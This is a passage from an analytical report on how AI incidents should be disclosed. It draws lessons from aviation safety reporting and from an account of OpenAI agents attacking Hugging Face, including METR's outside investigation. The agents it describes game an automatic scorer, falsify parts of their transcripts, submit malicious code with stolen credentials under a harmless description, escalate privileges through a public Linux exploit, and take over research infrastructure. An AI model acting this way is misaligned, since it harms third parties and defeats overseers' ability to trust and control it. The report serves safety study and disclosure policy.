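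Many of the causes of an incident that lie in training need no embargo. For example, the finding that unsolvable tasks encourage agents to probe their sandboxes gives outsiders no way to break into anyone's systems.

The pressure to publish is different too. In software, the finder of a vulnerability and the vendor are usually separate organisations, and the finder's deadline pushes the vendor to act. A developer that investigates its own model is both finder and vendor, but it can create some of the same pressure by announcing in its first notice when it will publish the details.

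### Proposals for flaws in AI models

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and a large group of researchers proposed a disclosure system for general-purpose AI, with standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and shared infrastructure to send each report to every affected developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute reports by subscription. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model.

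*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most had no fields for details that developers need, such as the exact model version and whether the user reached it through a website or another product. Someone who finds a flaw in many companies' models currently has to report it to each company. *FLARE-AI* presents an open-source tool that can send a single report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases.

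In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) focus on jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. They want an independent clearing house to notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Researchers could later publish their findings in general terms, without the full prompts.

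Their main complaint is about non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that reveal how to make chemical or biological weapons, but their terms can keep a finding secret even after a fix and leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer. Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking, has no such agreement and explicitly allows researchers to tell other companies. Government advice also favours allowing disclosure. CISA and the NSA advise against blanket restrictions and suggest stating embargo periods in advance, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have supported bug bounties for AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure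 for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right answer to jailbreaks, because it thinks jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Each side may be right about different flaws, since a filter can often stop a known kind of prompt quickly, while changing the model behaviour that the prompt exploits may require retraining.

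A clearing house would also have practical limits. Developers would have to choose to take part, and CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* warns that leaks become more likely as more people know a secret and the embargo gets longer. The proposals also mainly concern flaws that outsiders find in released models. OpenAI's research model was never released, so no outside researcher could have reported its behaviour before the break-in.

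### How much a description helps an attacker

How long an embargo should last depends partly on how much a written description helps attackers. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested AI agents on 15 known software flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description and only one (7%) without it. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) also cites the 87% figure. The difference was large, but 15 flaws is a small sample.

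*CVE-Bench* (2025) found a smaller gap in tests on web applications. Agents exploited up to 25% of the flaws with a description and up to 13% without one. One agent, AutoGPT, did better without a description when given five attempts, because it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. The advantage from a description was about twelvefold in the first study and twofold in the second, but the studies used different flaws and agents, so the difference does not establish a trend.

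*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 known flaws. The agents handled simple cases well but consistently failed on complex services that required a login and several connected components. They also performed poorly when information was incomplete, so an advisory that left out details would have slowed them down.

Models have since become much better at finding flaws by themselves. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands. It also says that writing exploits with frontier models is often expensive and that the models frequently refuse. Refusals did little to hold back OpenAI's agents, which ran with reduced safeguards. Cost may still deter many attackers, since JFrog estimates that the whole Hugging Face incident took 3 million GPU hours.

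Published exploit code can save an attacker much of the work of developing an exploit. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents noticed that the machine they were running on had a recently published Linux flaw. They downloaded a public exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. This is a single case, but it shows that highly capable agents still use published code when they can get it.

None of these studies measured how much a description helps the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence so far supports shortening the period of secrecy before a fix, because someone else is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. It also supports continuing to withhold working exploit code after the fix, while users update.

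A long embargo can quickly lose its value if attackers become more likely to find the flaw independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that an attacker does so. Over 13 weeks, roughly Project Zero's 90 days, the total chance is about 23% (1 − 0.98¹³). If AI raised the weekly chance to 10%, the total would be about 75%, and keeping it at 23% would mean shortening the embargo to two and a half weeks. The weekly rates are invented, and real ones would vary widely between flaws.

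Two and a half weeks is much shorter than the 42-day median in Project Zero's 2026 figures, and a rushed patch can cause new problems, as the Windows 7 update did. A vendor that needs longer can publish a workaround first. For an AI incident, the vendor could advise other developers to disconnect their package service from the internet while it finishes the patch.

An incident report could release its details in this order:

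| Detail | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| The kind of component that failed, temporary protection, and the date of the next update | In the first notice, within days |
| Causes in training, test design and the organisation | As soon as investigators can support them, without waiting for a patch |
| The product's name, the affected versions and the kind of flaw | When the fix is available, or at a fixed deadline if it is late |
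| A fuller technical description of the flaw | About 30 days after the fix |
| Working exploit code, and prompts that reliably cause harmful behaviour | Not in the public report |

If attackers start using the flaw or its details leak, the company should immediately name the product and publish the temporary protection, even if the patch isn't ready. It should handle full transcripts as carefully as exploit code, because the transcript of a successful attack may contain every command needed to repeat it.

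## Getting near misses reported and accidents explained: aviation's practice

An embargo is useful only once someone has reported a danger. People in aviation have worked for half a century on getting dangers reported, and they routinely explain one company's accident to its competitors. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Neither can fine an airline or suspend a pilot. Those powers belong to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

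### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

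That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). *Secret is safe*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), adds that the airline was United and that it reported the event, but the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975, then asked NASA to run it because it expected people to report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened a year later.

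### How a confidential report works

Anyone may file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens next.

1. The reporter describes the event on a form, which has a separate strip for their name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
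3. For all other reports, NASA can contact the reporter with questions. It stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt, and keeps no copy.
4. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named in the report. They also remove company names, according to NASA (2021), and may replace the airport's name with "ZZZ".
5. If the danger is urgent, NASA promptly alerts the FAA and others who can act on it.

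The immunity is narrower than people might expect. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, but it can still act on evidence from another source. If it finds a violation that way, it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
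- The person can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The stamped strip is the proof, so a pilot who has made a mistake has a good reason to report it quickly, even if nobody else seems to have noticed. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. Fewer than 20% enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of that month's reports, and mechanics filed 3%.

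The database shows that a danger exists but not how common it is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and it says these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction.

A reporter also usually knows only part of the cause. A pilot can explain that two warnings were easy to confuse, but probably not why the manufacturer designed them that way. Similarly, an AI engineer who reported a near miss might know that a sandbox had an open connection, but not which training tasks had taught the model to look for one.

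NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several lasting changes, including collision-warning systems and a 1981 rule against distracting pilots at critical moments, but acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

### How investigators explain an accident

International accident investigations follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each appoint a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer or airline.

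The lead country should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. If it needs longer, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. It sends its draft final report to the other countries in the investigation, which have 60 days to comment.

After a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Indonesia led the investigation. The NTSB assisted because Boeing had built the aircraft in the United States, but only Indonesia could release information, according to the NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. Indonesia published its final report within about a year. Ethiopia, which investigated a second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, published an interim report a day before the first anniversary of that crash but did not publish its final report until December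 2022.

For accidents in the United States, the NTSB invites companies to take part as "parties" if their products or staff were involved and they can supply technical experts. They may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties help collect facts and can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. Wei and Heim observe that access to information about the accident makes companies more willing to take part.

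This arrangement brings in the people who know the aircraft best, but they may also have the most to lose from the findings. A manufacturer could steer investigators towards pilot error, for example. Leaving the analysis to the NTSB reduces that risk, though it still depends on the parties for much of its technical information.

Official investigators can also disagree about a cause. A sensor gave false readings before the Ethiopian crash, and Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical problems dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off part of the sensor. It published its own comments, complaining that Ethiopia's report had left out the evidence for this. This gave readers a serious alternative explanation, which they rarely get when a company investigates itself.

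US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports, which contain the agency's analysis and finding of probable cause, as evidence in civil suits for damages. The bar doesn't cover the investigators' factual reports, so victims can still use the facts in court. The NTSB can therefore write about causes without courts using its conclusions to decide who pays damages. An AI company that publishes its own analysis has no equivalent protection.

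### Trade secrets and cockpit recordings

Accident investigators often need information that a manufacturer would never show a competitor. Section 1114 of Title 49 of the US Code allows the NTSB to disclose trade secrets in four situations:

- to another government agency that requests them for official use
- to a congressional committee responsible for the subject
- in court, under an order that keeps them confidential
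- to the public, in order to protect health and safety.

Before telling the public, the NTSB must notify the company and let it comment in writing or at a closed session. It can skip this step if the delay would harm health or safety.

The company can therefore object to publishing a detail but can't block it. In the AI incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves which details of their training to publish. Under the American aviation rule, a company could still argue that a less detailed description would be enough, but someone else would decide.

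Section 1114 has different rules for cockpit recordings, which bar the NTSB from ever publishing the audio but require it to publish any part of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. It does so at the public hearing or, if there is no hearing, when it releases most of its other factual reports. Annex 13 similarly allows investigators to include such material in a final report only when it is relevant to the analysis.

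The nearest equivalent in an AI incident is the transcript of a model run. Under a similar rule, a company would publish the passages that its causal claims rely on and keep the rest private. Publishing those passages would have resolved Mowshowitz's complaint about OpenAI's technical report.

The reasons for secrecy differ, though. The rule on recordings mainly protects the crew's privacy, while a model's transcript may contain exploit code, trade secrets or an outsider's personal data. The company would also have a reason to choose passages that support its own account, whereas the NTSB chooses from other people's conversations.

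### What airlines learned after the Lion Air crash

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610. The pilots kept countering it until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

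Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes three notices that operators received after the crash.

| Date in 2018 | Notice | What it told operators |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November | Boeing bulletin | False sensor data could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time, and again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. Pilots should follow an existing procedure and switch off the automatic control. |
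| 7 November | FAA emergency directive | A false reading from a single sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands. Pilots had to use the same procedure. |
| 10 November | Boeing message to operators | The aircraft had a system called MCAS. The message explained what activated it, how far and fast it moved the controls on the tail, and that it could act repeatedly. |

The first two notices described the symptoms in some detail and gave a procedure, but did not mention MCAS. Boeing sent a fuller explanation 12 days after the crash, following many requests from airlines.

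The FAA had removed a reference to MCAS from a draft of its directive. The agency's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later told Congress that the system's role was still unclear at the time, and that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognise the problem and follow the procedure without trying to diagnose MCAS.

That argument is sensible for a pilot with seconds to act, but much weaker for the people who train pilots, maintain aircraft or decide whether a fleet should keep flying. They had time to read an explanation and could have used one to judge whether the procedure was adequate.

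The procedure also depended on pilots recognising when to use it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure were quite different from those of the fault the procedure was designed for. Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's directive each listed nine possible signs, and Endsley thought the directive's list did not point clearly enough to an MCAS failure. Boeing also did not warn pilots in its bulletin that several alarms might go off at once. It had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

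One entry in the list was true but omitted a fault. It listed a warning that sensors disagree, followed by the words "if the AOA indicator option is installed" (AOA is angle of attack, which the sensors measure). The warning was supposed to work on every 737 MAX, but a software fault had disabled it on more than 80% of them. An airline could have worked out from the bulletin that its own aircraft lacked the warning, but not that this was a fault.

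### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a false sensor reading again triggered MCAS, killing 157 people. Ethiopia found that crews had lacked documentation about MCAS, a finding the NTSB called misleading because airlines had known about the system for four months by the time of the crash.

It is hard to blame the second crash on the missing name alone, because a fuller notice on 6 November would have given airlines the explanation only four days earlier. Endsley also faulted the FAA's directive for not requiring training on MCAS. The case is good evidence that a procedure can fail when its users don't understand the problem, but it also shows that explaining the problem may not be enough without training or a safer design.

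Comparing the two crashes also shows why a report should look beyond the part that failed. A repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the Lion Air plane's refurbished sensor. Airlines could have checked every refurbished sensor and still been exposed to the second crash, where the sensor failed for another reason. The important common factor was software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one false reading.

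The eventual fix addressed that software. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Boeing's new design used two flight control computers at once, and the FAA changed the minimum pilot training. Experts from nine other aviation authorities helped review how the FAA had certified the system.

In September 2019, before the final accident reports came out, the NTSB used the preliminary ones to recommend that manufacturers and regulators re-examine their assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. An AI company can likewise make recommendations when it understands a weakness in its testing but has not finished investigating the model.

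An AI notice could easily repeat the mistake of the November bulletin. Suppose a company advised other developers to name the permitted systems in every prompt, but did not explain that its model tended to act as if it had permission. A developer could follow the advice and still find the model using other systems late in a long run, when it was no longer taking the prompt into account.

### Do airlines learn from accidents and near misses?

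*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose earlier events had more varied causes generally went on to have fewer accidents than airlines whose events had similar causes. The researchers argue that varied causes make people search more deeply for explanations, while similar ones encourage simple answers such as blaming the pilot.

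Specialist airlines, which had a narrower range of operations, got most of the benefit. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology. This somewhat supports reporting several contributing factors, but also suggests that the same report may help some companies more than others.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines near misses more directly, using US data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline's accident rate fell after different kinds of event. It statistically compares each airline with its own record over time, so lasting differences between airlines cannot explain the results.

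Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious harm. People may have treated those events as proof that their safeguards worked.

Neither study can show that reading reports caused the improvements. An accident also brings new rules, press coverage and pressure from passengers, any of which could make airlines safer. But the finding about near misses suggests an easy change to how companies report them. For example, "A network filter blocked the model's request" sounds like a success. A better report would add that the filter was the only remaining barrier, and that without it the model would have submitted a false application to a government website.

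### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim's comparison covers nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Several of these industries have had problems that AI developers are likely to encounter.

| Industry | Experience | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | NASA runs a version of ASRS for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left | A trusted operator does not guarantee participation |
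| Healthcare | In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm | Most opportunities to learn come before anyone suffers serious harm |
| Pharmaceuticals | By one estimate, device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in a US regulator's main database | Voluntary reporting may miss much of what companies know |
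| Cybersecurity | Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen | Companies will use a badly drafted exemption |
| Pesticides | Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres all contribute information | People outside the developer may hold part of the explanation |

The rail figure may be misleading, because 23 large companies could employ a sizeable share of the industry's workers. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their comparison is better evidence of how those systems differ than of whether reporting makes an industry safer.

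They doubt that ASRS would work for AI without changes. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes in partnership with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A regulator that works very closely with AI companies could also end up serving their interests.

Vague rules can undermine compulsory reporting too. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers, unsure which defect documents they had to give a US regulator, gave misleading answers and denied that problems concerned safety. One later recalled its cars over the problems it had disputed. An AI company could similarly argue that a model's attempt to leave its sandbox was ordinary test behaviour, unless the rule defines which attempts must be reported.

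### Where the comparison with AI holds

The most obvious difference from aviation is that removing names from AI incident reports would hide very little. An anonymous report from an airline pilot could have come from thousands of people. If only five companies could have had a particular AI incident, an engineer at one of them who knew it hadn't happened there would have a one-in-four chance of guessing the company before reading any details. The causal detail that makes a report useful would narrow the choice further. Anyone who had followed the news would recognise an anonymous report about agents leaving messages on a package service.

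Confidentiality could still protect individual employees. A frontier developer may have thousands of staff, so an outside body could conceal who reported a near miss even if everyone guessed the company. The body could also combine similar near misses from several developers into one notice. But with so few developers, a second case might take a long time to appear, so this approach may be too slow for urgent warnings.

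Immunity in AI would also have to protect companies rather than individual engineers from penalties. The FAA's immunity is valuable to pilots because the agency can otherwise suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence, and penalties under AI reporting laws generally fall on companies. The immunity would need conditions like the FAA's, and could cover only near misses that the company reported promptly and did not cause deliberately.

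Such a waiver would let a company avoid a fine by classifying an event as a near miss rather than an incident. The company would then have a reason to stretch the definition, as companies did with encrypted data, so someone else would need to check the classification.

Aviation also produces many more comparable events than AI development does. NASA can notice that dozens of pilots have misread the same chart, and its analysts code every published report with a common vocabulary. AI developers have disclosed only a handful of serious incidents and do not agree on what to call them. Readers can't find a pattern by comparing many similar cases, so each AI incident report has to explain more by itself.

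Airlines also fly the same aircraft types. Boeing's procedure for the 737 MAX applied to every 737 MAX, so an airline could follow it without understanding the software. Two AI developers may have the same weakness in different models, tools and sandboxes. A procedure written for one may not work for the other, so the second developer needs to know how the weakness works to design its own fix.

A 30-day deadline for preliminary reports would suit AI, but the one-year deadline for final reports would need to be shorter, because developers may replace a model within months. OpenAI published its full report on Hugging Face far sooner than most accident reports appear, but it was reporting on itself.

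## Redacting the report and letting outsiders check it

A company that investigates its own incident can ask an outsider to check its account. The outsider reads material that the company will not publish, then says publicly how much of the account the material supports and whether the account leaves out anything important. METR and Redwood Research did this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

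### Six days on site

OpenAI announced the assessment on 29 July and said it would inform the company's own report. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, as they explain in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
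2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. They also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

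An investigator in that position needs to know whether the company has handed over everything relevant. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested this set by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

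OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. METR failed to trace only one, so the agents in the larger set very probably wrote more than 95% of the messages. Other investigators can use the same method wherever a company has two separate records of the same events.

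The extra data changed the findings. METR had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, the investigators learned that it was the name of an agent that had helped direct hundreds of others. They also discovered that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the false entries they found were obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones.

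OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may have been describing different records, but METR could not explain why the accounts differed because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. As a result, other developers do not know how far to trust such transcripts as evidence. Exchanging drafts would probably have resolved the discrepancy.

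### An AI model as the investigators' assistant

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading.

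METR found that these assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The assistant that summarised the episode did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. METR asked a second assistant to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

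METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that METR would have noticed. If the developer allowed it, a future investigation could give a sample of the transcripts to another company's model and compare the results.

### What the investigation did not cover

The agreement excluded several subjects that matter to other developers:

- how the behaviour arose in training
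- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how much the agents compromised
- how OpenAI investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes were adequate

Leaving out training was the most serious of these omissions. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company's training in teamwork might explain why agents followed requests from strangers on the board, but METR could not investigate this. Other developers therefore have only OpenAI's word that this training led to the unofficial collaboration.

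OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read came from the final week. The period began when agents first gained administrator access to the package service and ended with the last significant attack on Hugging Face. These dates suit a study of that attack, but they exclude the first message board in May and the events of 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, then its next model for release, but with different later training.

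### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR marked gaps in the text or in notes, usually giving intellectual property as the reason.

| What OpenAI removed or limited | What readers still have | Cost to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning beyond 30 excerpts | Paraphrases, marked as such | Small to moderate |
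| Exact numbers of agents and the size of their budgets | "Tens of thousands" of agents, many of which ran for days | Moderate |
| How the research model was trained and used | OpenAI's own account of training in persistence and teamwork | Large |
| How often sandboxes restarted, and how METR measured this | The approximate timing of the restarts | Small |
| Names of some outside services not yet linked to the incident | The kind of service | Small |

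METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. Developers can learn from the public paraphrases how the agents justified themselves, but cannot use them to test a monitor, which has to recognise a model's real wording. Limiting the number of excerpts also protects secrets imprecisely, since an excerpt beyond the limit might reveal nothing sensitive. OpenAI could instead have reviewed each excerpt for what it disclosed.

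The missing reasoning budgets matter because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. Another developer would like to know at what budget to start watching its own agents more closely. OpenAI could have kept the exact figures secret and still given a rough multiple of the budget available to customers.

METR replaced the name of the main coordinating agent with "PHASEONE[big]", probably because the original name included the size of the agent's budget. This replacement worked well because readers still learn that the budget was large, which is what they need to follow the story. METR's chart of sandbox restarts is less helpful, because METR may have rounded the counts in a way it deliberately does not describe. Readers can see from the chart when restarts happened, but they can't compare the counts with their own.

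The most serious loss was the information about training. A developer judging whether its own models are at risk needs to know roughly how much of this training involved teamwork and what kinds of tasks it used. Even a short description could have helped, as Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5's training tasks did.

### An omission that nobody marked

If a report marks where it leaves something out, readers can at least see the gap. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, but a developer may change them, and OpenAI did not answer her question about this.

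METR partly fills the gap by reporting that the instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified flaw in each program and warned that any other approach would fail. That warning may have made the agents focus more on how their methods would be graded. Another developer could run the test with and without the warning, but would need the exact wording to repeat OpenAI's conditions. Publishing the prompt would have revealed very little to rivals, since most of it may already be public.

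Forlini also found OpenAI's report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July, which includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

### What the redaction statement covers

A redaction statement tells readers what kind of information is missing and whether it mattered to the conclusions. METR states on the first page of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

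The statement gave the investigators some leverage. If OpenAI had cut an important finding and refused any wording that acknowledged the cut, METR could have changed the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. An auditor who refuses to approve a company's accounts gives a similar warning without publishing the accounts.

But METR could vouch only for the conclusions it was allowed to reach. A reader who skips the description of the scope might take the statement as reassurance about training or OpenAI's response, which METR did not examine. A detail can also be useful to other developers without affecting METR's conclusions. METR could establish what the agents did without publishing their budgets, but a developer setting its own limits would have wanted those figures.

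### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The two reports published on 26 August emphasise different motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. According to a statement from METR and Redwood Research quoted by Forlini, the agents spent "nearly all of their effort" convincing the scorer that they had found the answer legitimately.

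METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The evidence also comes from the agents' own words, so it supports the claim but does not establish it.

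OpenAI's shorter summary still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but it is closer to METR's view because it also covers the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer. Someone who read only the technical report could easily miss this.

The two motives call for different precautions. If agents are looking for solutions, a developer should choose tasks with no published answers and block the sites most likely to host answers. Those steps would have done little to stop agents that already had the answer, which they could generate because the test used a default secret value from ExploitGym's published materials. A developer running a public test should replace any such value with its own.

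If agents are trying to satisfy a scorer they do not understand, the developer should tell them accurately how it works and watch for attempts to inspect it. If OpenAI had told its agents that the scorer did not check their methods, it might have prevented the attack, but the agents could then have submitted the answers they had generated, which would have ruined the test. Rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks, as OpenAI now plans to do more often, would help with both motives. A developer could compare these precautions in a simulation like the one Anthropic built of the incident.

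### How independent the investigators were

OpenAI had a say in the questions, set the dates, supplied the data and decided which non-public details could appear. A company with that much control could steer an investigation away from its mistakes without altering the findings. The subjects excluded here included the warnings that staff missed and the decision to restart the tests, which are the parts most embarrassing to OpenAI.

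The answer to the question that OpenAI added was useful, even if the question could look like an invitation to blame the test. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of its tasks, or about 270 to 360, cannot be solved as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, so if the creators are right, roughly 70 to 160 impossible tasks had received a correct answer at some point. The estimate may be too high, or models may have been scoring by unintended means before the incident. Neither report discusses this discrepancy, which other users of the test could investigate in their own results.

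METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. It stands by the report's substantive claims.

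METR considers the arrangement an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own investigation, shared unredacted reasoning, and supplied more data when METR showed that the first set was incomplete. Without that cooperation, the public would have had much less evidence about the agents' motives.

Readers can put considerable trust in the investigation's account of what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July, because METR could test whether its records were complete. For the days before that, METR had only one transcript and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. The investigation did not independently check OpenAI's conduct. A stronger agreement would let the investigators choose some of the questions and let the company remove information only for reasons listed in advance. Under the US aviation rule, the company would have no veto.

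### METR's review of Anthropic's redactions

An outsider can also review redactions in a report that the company wrote itself. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns a document in which Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions and asked it to judge the redactions on four criteria:

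- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether its stated reasons were sound
- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether any removal affected METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic removed details of how it trains models and filters their data, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Its reasons were commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse. METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurs in the text.

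METR did ask for one improvement, because Anthropic had redacted evidence that METR considered important to its own conclusions. The evidence supported Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then disclosed what kind of evidence it had shown METR, including an estimate of the increase in computing power used for training, but did not publish the estimate itself. Readers learned what supported the claim and that an outsider had seen it, though METR could not verify the estimate directly.

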